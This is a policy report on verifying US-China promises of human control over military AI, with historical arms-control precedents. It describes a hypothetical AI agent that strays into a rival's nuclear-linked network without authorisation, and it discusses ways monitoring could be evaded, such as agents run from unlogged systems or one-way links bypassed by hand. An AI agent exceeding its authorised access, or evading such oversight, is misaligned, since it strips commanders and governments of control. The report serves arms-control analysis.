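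Southland can give the time of the intrusion, the addresses and accounts the agent used, and the moment it stopped. It will not want to reveal how the agent works or which flaw in Northland's software the agent exploited, because it may hope to use that flaw again. By asking, Northland also reveals how quickly its technicians detect intruders. Triolo thinks how long the US-China channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

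**Northland might not believe the message.** An attacker would also claim to have made a mistake, if only to gain time. The Washington Times (2020) reported that American officials and specialists worried that an adversary could use crisis links with China for deception. Suppose Northland's officers consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Southland to report a real accident 90% of the time and to falsely claim one in 60% of attacks. After the message, the chance that it was an accident is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, only slightly higher than the 50% they started with.

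The message is more convincing if it contains something an attacker would not want to give up. A list of every account the agent used would let Northland close them and end the attack, so perhaps only 5% of attackers would send it. Even if only half of innocent governments sent it, the chance that the incident was an accident would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, once Northland received the list. Northland would still have to search for accounts that Southland left off.

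A channel can also make governments careless, as the Chinese objection suggests. If Southland knows it can explain away a stray agent, it may test less strictly, or send agents on purpose and call them accidents. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue that would help, in which the two countries agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information routinely and review incidents afterwards. A government could plausibly deny ordering one intrusion, but five in a year against the same radar network would be hard to explain at the annual meeting. These reviews would have less shared evidence than those between the American and Soviet navies, whose crews had both seen the encounter, because Northland and Southland would each hold only their own half of the computer logs.

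## Could anyone check that a promise of human control is kept?

A broken promise of human control may leave no evidence, whereas both governments eventually knew that something had happened when Southland's stray agent entered Northland's network. If software takes over an officer's task in a Chinese or American command post, outsiders may not notice until a crisis, and perhaps not even then. The statements from Lima and Shenzhen are also too vague for an observer to know what to look for, so firmer terms are needed before anyone can check.

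### What firmer terms would say

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, contains proposals by Melanie Sisson, from an American perspective, and Tianjiao Jiang, from a Chinese one. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times, Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

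Sisson's rule goes further than the Lima sentence because it covers attacks on the command system as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still let both countries attack each other's command networks as long as a person gave the order. But Southland would have broken the rule by accident, since nobody ordered its agent into Northland's network. The risk of breaking the rule this way would give governments a reason to test such agents behind better barriers.

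Jiang also wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", which could take a long time. The members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue found that they first needed two parallel glossaries, one by each national team. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* appeared in August 2024, and the dialogue added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. These experts cannot commit their governments to anything, and officials would probably be slower.

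Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states could more practically start by telling each other which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising, and then work out how each might affect the different functions of nuclear command. One such attribute might be that a system keeps changing its behaviour after engineers install it. Two governments could agree that they do not want this in a warning system even if they have not agreed on what human control means.

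CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) similarly urges Washington to develop technical criteria for how and when to keep humans involved in nuclear processes. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals for the US Congress, gives an example of a measurable term, though for conventional weapons. It proposes requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and some exceptions for urgent defence. Anyone with access to the weapon's clock could check this. But five seconds is barely enough to read a sentence, and an officer could comply by waiting five seconds without considering the decision.

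For nuclear command, the general pledge could become three clauses like these, which are invented for illustration:

- **Launch.** No missile can fire until two people at separate posts have entered codes by hand. No computer that runs AI stores the codes or has a connection that could carry a command to the launcher.
- **Cyberattack.** No AI agent enters the other country's nuclear command networks unless a named officer has approved that operation in advance and signed a record of it.
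- **Warning.** Before a software-generated warning reaches the head of state, two officers examine data from two kinds of sensor and write down their own judgement. They do this before they see the software's conclusion.

A breach of any of these would be something specific, such as a cable, a missing signature or a time stamp in the wrong order. In the missile crisis between Northland and Southland, the launch clause would have changed nothing, because people made every decision. The warning clause might have helped at minute 3, when a program mistook a conventional attack for a nuclear one, but it would also have used up some of the few minutes Northland's president had.

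### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors have usually been able to count physical objects. Satellites can photograph missile silos. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors visited bases to check how many warheads a missile carried. A government that broke such a limit had to build and hide something large.

An engineer can copy a program to a thousand machines in an afternoon, or replace it an hour after inspectors leave, without changing how the machines look. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run large models, would find no physical trace that distinguished a prohibited computation from a permitted one.

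Finding the software would not show whether the promise is kept either, because a language model that drafts supply orders at a missile base today could summarise a launch alert tomorrow with no change to its code. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a wider dilemma in which states may want to restrain military competition in a technology but do not want to give up its valuable civilian uses. A ban on language models at missile bases would be easier to check than a ban on using them for warning, but the armed forces would also lose the use of them for supply orders.

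The presence of a person proves little, because an inspector in a command post could watch an officer press a button without learning whether the officer had thought about it. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI asks someone to approve a strike, it is already far too late for that person to keep control. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, raised a related concern about nuclear operations in September 2026. He said the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*).

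### The trade-off between transparency and security

Even if inspectors could learn what they needed to know, a government might refuse to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that because weapons are expensive, rivals should often prefer to limit them together. In its account, the main reason they seldom do is monitoring, which must reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state.

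The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information that helps a rival monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. Iraq's fear of spying therefore had a real basis, although it also had other reasons for obstructing the inspectors, including a record of concealment.

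To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a rival must see 60% of a nuclear command system to detect a breach of a broad promise, such as "humans control all AI in nuclear command", but each government can safely show only 40%. The two governments could not reach a deal, even if both fully intended to keep the promise. Checking the launch clause might require seeing only 30%, mostly hardware near the missiles, so inspections that showed between 30% and 40% would satisfy both sides.

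The more secretive government sets the limit. If the United States can tolerate 40% but China only 25%, they cannot verify the launch clause either. China's tolerance is probably lower, because it has fewer warheads and depends more on hiding them. The percentages simplify a great deal, since revealing one network diagram could do more damage than a week of visits to a missile base. But they suggest that the two governments could reach a deal by writing narrower clauses or finding verification methods that reveal less.

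A check can be useful even if it isn't certain to catch a violation. If a yearly check has a 20% chance of catching a continuing violation, five checks have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching it at least once. This assumes that the checks are independent. But a violator whose hiding place worked the first time will probably use it again, in which case later checks add little.

Rivals sometimes accept light monitoring. In a book on arms control, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead states to hedge by turning informal understandings into written agreements with only light monitoring. States that expect deception may also take a calculated risk on an agreement at such times, but with intensive verification. Washington and Beijing already have an informal understanding about human control, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so they could conceivably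 put that understanding in writing with light monitoring. According to War on the Rocks, Bessent said before the September summit that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Neither government has indicated how much of its military AI it would show.

### Possible checks

The easiest check is to read what the other government publishes. Su and colleagues propose national declarations in which each nuclear-armed state explains its plans for AI in its nuclear forces. India has already published an outline of its command structure, in which a political council alone can authorise nuclear use and an executive council advises it. If India added that no software may send a warning directly to the political council, Pakistani officials would know what to ask about and would notice if the sentence were later removed.

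The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not fully studied the technology. This wording is reassuring about 2024, but it does not commit Russia to keeping a human in that decision in later years.

Foreign governments cannot tell from a declaration whether officers follow it. A declaration is more credible if a domestic institution can enforce it. American legislators tried to make that possible in 2023 with a bill to bar federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Congress can call officials to testify about such a law, while China's legislature offers foreign governments no comparable reassurance.

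Governments could also exchange testing standards. Perry World House points out that standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so an agreement could cite them more easily than secret military programmes. Jensen and colleagues found that models can change their advice when someone repeats a question. A joint standard could therefore bar staff from using any model that does not give the same advice in at least 95 of 100 repetitions. American and Chinese engineers could each run that test on public models and compare the results.

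If two powers shared their test requirements, each would learn what the other considers an adequate test, but not whether the software in a real command post had passed it. The details can also be sensitive. If one army requires its warning software to recognise a particular decoy, its rival may infer that the decoy has fooled the software before.

Inspectors could check the launch clause by examining the physical separation between launchers and computers that run AI. They would trace the cables at a missile base and watch a crew enter codes by hand, and would not have to read any software. Su and colleagues cite permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right codes, as an example of past cooperation among nuclear-armed states. The hosts could protect secrets by covering equipment that is irrelevant to the clause, as hosts covered warheads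 during New START inspections.

Leaders also have selfish reasons to keep such safeguards. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, observes that authentication and containment protect a commander's control against hackers and faulty systems. Commanders more often resist safeguards that require a second person to agree, because these limit the commander's own power. This suggests a government would accept separate posts for missile crews more easily than a rule that a second person must sign the president's orders.

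An inspection of this kind would miss a hidden radio receiver, or a forbidden connection at a base that the inspectors did not visit. Submarines are even harder to inspect, because they receive orders by radio at sea and their owners don't want anyone near them. Physical separation also doesn't prevent a false warning from persuading people to enter the codes.

A **one-way data link** would allow a limited connection. A transmitter at one end of an optical fibre sends pulses of light to a detector at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, so nothing can travel back along the fibre. If this is the only link between a missile base and an AI planning system, planners can see which missiles are ready, but the AI cannot send the base a command. To check the link, visiting inspectors could choose two devices at random from a batch, take one apart and watch their hosts install the other.

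The inspectors would then know about only one fibre. They might miss another connection, and an officer could bypass the device by reading the AI's recommendation and typing it into the base's computer. The link also carries information whether or not it is true.

Officers from one country could **observe the other's exercises**. NATO and Warsaw Pact states agreed in Stockholm in 1986 to invite observers to their large military manoeuvres. No government would admit a rival to a working nuclear command post, but a crew could run a drill in an ordinary room with substitute software. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts, 20 of which the organisers have deliberately made wrong. If a crew rejects 18 of those 20 and accepts most of the sound alerts, it is using its own judgement, whereas a crew that rejects only two of the 20 is approving nearly everything on the screen.

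This is the only one of these checks that directly tests what people do, and it would also show whether two officers have time to carry out the warning clause. But the hosts choose the crew and can coach it. Also, nobody in the room believes that missiles are really coming, and people may trust a machine more when they are frightened.

Cryptography partly addresses the problem that engineers can change files without leaving a visible trace. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct a long, complex file from its fingerprint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a related scheme, a cryptographic escrow that lets states verify treaty declarations step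 by step.

Under the cyberattack clause, Southland could fingerprint every log entry and signed approval and give Northland the fingerprints each night, which would reveal almost nothing. After an incident like the one with the stray agent, Southland would disclose only the relevant entries. Northland would recompute their fingerprints to confirm that nobody had edited the entries since Southland sent the fingerprints, so Southland could not forge an approval a week later. A check would therefore require less visibility, perhaps little enough for both governments to tolerate.

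But Southland could run other agents from a second system and keep no record of them. Fingerprints help check whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks both.

Researchers have also proposed building checks into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using a mechanism on the chip as a trusted third party, because it is difficult to find any institution that all major powers would trust. The mechanism would confirm that the chip's owner had followed an agreed rule without exposing the owner's secrets, and could block a forbidden computation. If it worked, it would largely avoid the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

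Hardware that shows which program a chip ran is less suitable for nuclear command than for large AI models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a report that found such hardware is possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy. The proposals mostly concern the huge numbers of chips that large models need, whereas a program that classifies missile launches may run on a few old ones. Neither power is likely to put a chip that its rival helped design near its nuclear forces. Even if the chip worked perfectly, it could show only which program ran, not whether an officer questioned the result.

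The table gives a rough judgement of how much evidence each check could provide for the three invented clauses.

| Check | Launch | Cyberattack | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared doctrine | Little | Little | Little |
| Exchanged testing standards | None | Some, on how well agents stay within limits | Some, on the software but not the officers |
| Physical separation | Strong, at the bases visited | None | None |
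| One-way data links | Strong, for the links inspected | None | None |
| Observed exercises | Some | None | Some |
| Cryptographic fingerprints | Little | Some, if the logs are complete | Some, on whether anyone altered records later |
| Checks built into chips | Little | Little at present | Little at present |

Compliance with the launch clause can be checked with the strongest evidence, but governments already say they do not want to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The warning clause addresses the more likely danger, and to verify it two governments would have to combine several weak checks and accept considerable doubt.

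### Are unverifiable promises worthless?

Some critics think such doubt is a reason not to sign at all. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank, ridicules the assumption that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It also argues that the US government is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, so it keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

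The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which followed a compromise between Washington and Moscow, is strong evidence for this view. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty does not provide for routine inspections. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other side or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

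The Soviet government signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes worked on weapons using diseases such as plague and smallpox. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

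Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector rather than an inspection. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States at first raised his information with Moscow in private, which is roughly what NIPP criticises. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and the three countries agreed that year to visit one another's sites. The visits ended within a few years, largely because the countries could not agree on access to Russia's military laboratories. In its reports, the US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme.

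The treaty failed to stop a government that wanted the weapons and thought it could hide them, but it did have some effect. Because the programme was illegal, Soviet leaders had to hide it behind civilian institutes, and Yeltsin had a recognised rule to return to when he ordered it closed. Inspection powers do not guarantee a better result, because governments have to be willing to use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a party to demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nobody has ever conducted one.

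The credibility of an unverified promise also depends on what a government would gain by breaking it. Leaders already have their own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and a secret automated launch system could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. The Lima sentence is therefore fairly believable without inspections. The temptation to break a promise of human control is greater with cyberattacks, because an AI agent that does not wait for approval may reach its target first.

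The warning clause falls between these cases. Having two officers study the sensor data protects Northland from its own false alarms even if Southland's officers trust their screens, so Northland could adopt the rule without an agreement. But the procedure takes time, and generals who expect to lose their missiles within minutes may quietly drop it, even if their government has promised to follow it.

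## When have agreements between two powers grown into wider regimes?

Even a promise that the United States and China could verify would bind only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. Since the 1960s, pairs of powers have tried several times to extend a two-party agreement to all states. They succeeded on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons. They partly succeeded on cyber theft of trade secrets, and failed on radiological weapons and intermediate-range missiles.

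### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The drafts were incompatible because the United States was considering a nuclear force that NATO members would own jointly, and the Soviet Union would not accept any wording that permitted it. A once-confidential history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, now online as ACDA (2025), describes how the two governments overcame this disagreement.

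By the summer of 1966, the agency had concluded that the joint force would not go ahead. President Johnson was willing to sign a treaty that ruled it out, but not to abandon it publicly. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested that the treaty list only what it prohibited. The United States could then keep stationing nuclear weapons in West Germany without the Soviet Union having to endorse the practice. That December, the American negotiator William Foster and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, tentatively agreed on the first two articles. States with nuclear weapons would not transfer them or help others make them, and other states would not make or accept them.

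America's allies knew about the talks but had not seen the wording. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, angrily criticized Foster by name in public. After months of discussion, Washington and Bonn agreed on a list of American interpretations, under which NATO could continue its nuclear planning. Foster gave Roshchin the list in April 1967 without asking for his opinion. Roshchin replied only that unilateral interpretations would not bind the Soviet Union. According to ACDA, a Soviet rejection of the list would have wrecked the treaty.

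The United States and the Soviet Union could not settle inspections in the same way. West Germany, Italy and their partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, already had a joint inspection system and wanted it to count towards the treaty's requirements. Soviet officials dismissed this as allies inspecting one another. Rather than wait, the two delegations agreed to recommend leaving Article III, on inspections, blank. According to the NonPro Archive's (2023) summary of an American archive document, the United States also accepted a Soviet article on the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the Soviet side left out an article on security assurances.

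On 24 August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, because Moscow did not want a joint document. The committee suited them well because they had created it by bilateral agreement in 1961, according to the U.S. State Department, and chaired it together. It included allies of both powers and eight non-aligned countries.

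The draft treaty asked much more of countries without nuclear weapons than of those that had them. Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, argued that the issue was whether nations would stop a bad situation from getting worse, not this inequality. Many of the committee's other members disagreed. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* lists only Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland as supporting the text without reservations.

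Mexico's delegate expressed "deep satisfaction" with the draft, according to a record of the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, but Mexico asked the two powers to move their intentions on disarmament from the preamble into the articles, where they would become obligations. The two powers agreed to an article on negotiating "in good faith" to end the arms race, but removed Mexico's reference to a complete ban on nuclear tests. They also accepted Mexican proposals on regional nuclear-free zones and on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which many governments then expected to use for digging canals and harbours.

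Sweden persuaded them to mention nuclear disarmament explicitly in the new article and to allow a review conference every five years if most parties wanted one. Italy, West Germany and Japan objected to giving up nuclear weapons permanently when the nuclear powers had promised so little. In return, they got a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty.

The two powers refused any change to the first two articles. They rejected Brazil's demand that every country be free to develop its own peaceful nuclear explosives, because such a device would also work as a bomb. They also rejected India's proposal to stop making material for warheads, and every other disarmament measure with specific terms. Other states could obtain new procedures and general commitments, but no limit on the two powers' own arsenals.

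Negotiators did not agree on the inspection article until January 1968. Under the compromise, the Euratom countries could negotiate with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a group, and the agency would use their existing records where it could. The United States and Britain also volunteered to open their civilian nuclear sites to inspectors, which answered some of the complaints about unequal treatment. The Soviet Union refused to do the same.

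The committee never endorsed the treaty. Roshchin had warned in August 1967 that endorsement would require unanimity, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*. In March 1968, the co-chairs could not persuade the other members to include the draft in the committee's report, so they attached it as an annex and took it to the General Assembly, where a majority was enough.

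On 13 May, the American and Soviet delegations counted 60 to 80 likely supporters among 124 states, which was not yet a comfortable majority. Several African governments resented American pressure to endorse a treaty that South Africa, which was close to being able to build a bomb, was not prepared to sign. When an American official warned Latin American delegates against reopening the text, Chile's representative accused him of making "arguments of authority". The two powers then offered changes they privately called "cosmetic", including revised wording on peaceful uses and a new paragraph on the UN Charter's ban on force. The revised resolution gained 20 more co-sponsors, 13 of them Latin American.

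American experts also travelled to Japan, Australia and South Africa to explain what the treaty would allow. They told the Australians that enriching uranium under inspection would be legal but that building a prototype bomb would not. Such visits won votes without any change to the treaty's text, but they did not always secure a signature. South Africa, for example, supported the Assembly's resolution but made no promise to join.

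On 12 June 1968 the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including France, India and Brazil. Governments began signing it on 1 July, 19 months after Foster and Roshchin had agreed on its core, and it entered into force in March 1970. Moscow delayed its ratification until West Germany was about to sign, which suggests that it most wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb.

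Both powers gained a great deal from other countries' restraint and gave up little. Other states gained access to civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, and a promise of disarmament that governments still argue about at every review conference.

### Biological weapons

Britain, rather than the United States or the Soviet Union, suggested the approach that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a 1968 British working paper proposed dealing with biological weapons first and leaving chemical weapons for later. Britain followed it with a draft convention in July 1969. That November, President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, so a ban would require the United States to give up almost nothing more. But the Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty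 on both kinds of weapon, and the talks made no progress in 1970.

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet side dropped this demand. Washington and Moscow then repeated the procedure they had used for the NPT. On 5 August they submitted separate drafts in Geneva that were identical except for the title, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*. Six Soviet allies co-sponsored Moscow's draft. A revised version followed on 28 September with twelve sponsors, according to the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological Weapons* (1971). The four new sponsors were Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands, all American allies.

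The General Assembly commended the Biological Weapons Convention in December 1971 by 110 votes to 0, according to FAS. The convention opened for signature in April 1972, eight months after the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and entered into force in March 1975.

Many non-aligned countries had feared that a separate treaty on biological weapons would leave chemical weapons untouched, so the draft included an article obliging every party to negotiate in good faith on banning those too. Muskie (1971), in *Ban on Biological Weapons*, pointed the US Senate to this article the day after the drafts appeared and hoped it would lead to a ban on chemical weapons. As with the disarmament article in the NPT, the two powers promised future negotiations in exchange for immediate support.

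But the speed of the agreement weakened the treaty. Britain's original draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate reports that a country had used biological weapons. The superpowers' version left out this provision, which made the treaty easier for other governments to accept and easier for the Soviet Union to violate.

### Chemical weapons

Multilateral talks on chemical weapons came first. By 1984 the Conference on Disarmament was already working on a treaty and had new proposals from the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The chairman of the negotiations, Rolf Ekéus of Sweden, called these a "hopeful sign", according to *Conference on Disarmament ends work for 1984*. Verification was especially difficult because ordinary factories make many of the ingredients of chemical weapons, and governments did not want foreign inspectors to learn their companies' secrets.

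The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons, tried out verification on each other. On 23 September 1989, their foreign ministers signed a memorandum in Wyoming on exchanging data and visits. The United States had sought such an arrangement since 1984 to help the global negotiations, according to FAS's *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996). The two governments exchanged figures on their stocks that December and completed the first visits in 1990. The more detailed inspections, five for each side, did not take place until 1994, after the global treaty was finished.

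In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to destroy most of their chemical weapons. They would stop production, reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons of chemical agent each by 2002, and let inspectors confirm the destruction. The text, which FAS has published, refers to their "special responsibility" and commits them to begin without waiting for the multilateral convention. They also promised to encourage every country capable of making chemical weapons to join that convention, according to a White House fact sheet.

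The 1990 agreement never entered into force. In 1992 the American and Russian presidents still promised to update it and bring it into force promptly, according to govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992). But negotiators completed the Chemical Weapons Convention that year. The convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, three years and four months after the Wyoming memorandum, and entered into force in 1997.

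It is hard to tell how much the two powers' agreements contributed to the chemical weapons ban. They showed other governments that even the countries with the largest chemical arsenals would accept inspectors. But the Cold War was also ending, and Iraq's use of poison gas against Iran and Iraqi Kurds had given many countries a strong reason to want a ban. The multilateral talks might have succeeded without the bilateral agreements, though probably more slowly.

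Other states also obtained more than Washington and Moscow had first offered. Under the 1990 agreement, each power would have kept 5,000 tons of chemical weapons, and the United States wanted to hold a small reserve until every capable country had joined the global ban. Many governments objected to a treaty that would let some parties keep weapons others had to renounce. President George H. W. Bush gave up the reserve in May 1991, and the convention requires all parties to destroy their chemical weapons. It also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join, which gives governments with a chemical industry a commercial reason to do so.

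### The pledge against commercial cyber theft

For years, American officials accused Chinese military hackers of stealing companies' secrets, and in 2014 the Justice Department charged several of the hackers. Before President Xi's state visit in September 2015, officials told reporters that the White House was considering sanctions. CFR's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* concludes that the threat of sanctions seemed to have worked.

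On 25 September, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage (full wording in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*). They also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime and to set up a hotline. The pledge did not restrict spying for national security, which both governments intended to continue.

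Analysts disagreed about how much China had conceded. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* said China appeared to have accepted, for the first time, the American distinction between commercial theft and security espionage. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* noted that neither government had ever admitted to commercial theft, so the promise restated what both already claimed. It still welcomed the pledge as an explicit norm, but said compliance would need further work. The two readings are compatible, since a government can accept a new rule while denying that it ever broke it.

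The pledge spread faster than any of the treaties. Britain soon reached a similar agreement with China, and Germany was expected to follow in 2016, according to ORF's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*. In November 2015, seven weeks after the Rose Garden announcement, G20 leaders repeated the pledge in their communiqué from Antalya, Turkey. The Carnegie Endowment calls this a landmark in cyber diplomacy because the group included rivals as well as allies.

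The other governments gained some protection for their own companies without having to ratify anything, admit inspectors or give up any spying they would openly defend. Because the communiqué required so little of them, a victim could invoke only its wording.

Evidence on whether China kept the promise is mixed. In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a sharp decline in intrusions by groups it linked to China, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. American indictments, a reorganisation of China's armed forces and better concealment by the hackers could all help explain the decline. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. China denied such accusations. Outsiders could not settle the dispute without knowing who ordered an intrusion and whether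 a company later used the stolen files.

This case most resembles the Lima statement on human control in form, because it too began as one sentence from a meeting between Xi and an American president. It shows that such a sentence can spread within weeks, but not that it changes behaviour.

### Radiological weapons

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material to harm people without a nuclear explosion. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union appears ever to have considered them very useful. In 1977 the Soviet Union included them in a draft treaty on new weapons of mass destruction, along with particle beams, infrasound and electromagnetic radiation, according to UNIDIR's *New Types and Systems of WMD* (2023). The United States would not ban such a broad list of mostly hypothetical weapons, but it agreed to discuss radiological ones.

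On 10 July 1979, shortly after Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter met in Vienna, the two governments presented the main elements of a treaty to the Geneva negotiating body, by then called the Committee on Disarmament. East Germany welcomed this as a first step towards a wider ban. In March 1980 the committee set up a working group.

The group never produced a treaty. Some non-aligned countries saw little point in banning a weapon that nobody had while the two powers kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and they disliked a definition that carefully excluded nuclear weapons. Sweden wanted to make the treaty more useful by prohibiting attacks on nuclear power stations, which could spread far more radiation than any purpose-built weapon. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 made that idea more popular and more divisive. In 1983 the delegates worked in two groups, one on the weapons and one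 on attacks on nuclear facilities. The subject stayed on the agenda into the 1990s.

The procedure had also changed since the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union no longer chaired the committee, which had grown to 40 members and decided by consensus. They could have taken the draft to the General Assembly, as they did in 1968, but they didn't consider the subject important enough to justify the effort. Relations between them also worsened badly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

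### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries scrapped 2,692 missiles under the treaty, according to Oneindia (2007). After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty still covered only the United States and former Soviet republics, while other countries were building missiles of the same kind.

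Russian leaders increasingly considered this unfair. President Vladimir Putin and others suggested that the treaty was incompatible with Russia's security, and some officials threatened to leave, as Crook noted in *United States and Russia reaffirm support for INF treaty*. Inviting all other countries to join was an alternative to withdrawal. After talks between the two countries' foreign and defence ministers in October 2007, Russia said that all countries "without exclusion" should take part, according to a transcript from the Acronym Institute.

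On 25 October, Washington and Moscow issued a joint statement at the General Assembly that reaffirmed the treaty and called on interested countries to discuss giving it a "global character" by renouncing the same missiles. Russia told the First Committee that a growing number of states were acquiring such missiles or trying to, and the American delegate also warned about their spread, according to the United Nations' *Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty Grows ‘Quantitatively and Qualitatively’ Each Day* (2007). In February 2008, Russia presented the outline of a global treaty to the Conference on Disarmament.

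No other country gave up its missiles as a result. The United States and Russia could do without this class of weapon more easily than most, because they had intercontinental missiles, bombers and submarines. China, India, Pakistan and Iran relied on shorter-range missiles to deter their neighbours. The statement offered them nothing in return for giving these up, such as cuts in the American and Russian weapons that could still reach them. In 2017 the commander of US forces in the Pacific, Harry Harris, told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China joined.

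Moscow may not have expected them to accept, but a refusal would still have given an excuse to Russian officials who wanted to leave the treaty. In the end the United States withdrew, in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile and complaining that China was free to build such missiles without limit.

### What separates the cases

| Case | What the two agreed first | How it reached others | What others obtained | Result |
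|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two core articles, December 1966 | Identical drafts in Geneva, then a majority vote in the General Assembly | Civilian nuclear technology, reviews, a promise of disarmament talks | Signature after 19 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Identical drafts, August 1971 | Geneva committee, then the General Assembly | A wider ban and a promise of talks on chemical weapons | Signature after 8 months |
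| Chemical Weapons Convention | Data exchange in 1989, destruction agreement in 1990 | Multilateral talks already under way in Geneva | Equal obligations for all and easier trade in chemicals | Signature after 3 years and 4 months |
| Pledge on commercial cyber theft | One sentence, September 2015 | Bilateral copies and a G20 communiqué | The same promise for their own companies | Wide adoption after 7 weeks; compliance disputed |
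| Radiological weapons | Main elements of a treaty, July 1979 | Geneva committee, by consensus | Very little | No treaty |
| Intermediate-range missiles | A treaty in 1987, a call to widen it in 2007 | Statement at the General Assembly, then an outline in Geneva | Nothing specific | No new members; treaty ended in 2019 |

It clearly helps if the two powers place little military value on what they give up. The United States had already abandoned biological weapons, and the NPT let both powers keep their nuclear arsenals. But the draft treaty on radiological weapons failed even though neither power wanted them. What other countries have to give up matters at least as much. In the missile case, Washington and Moscow were asking other countries to give up weapons that were more important to those countries than to the two powers.

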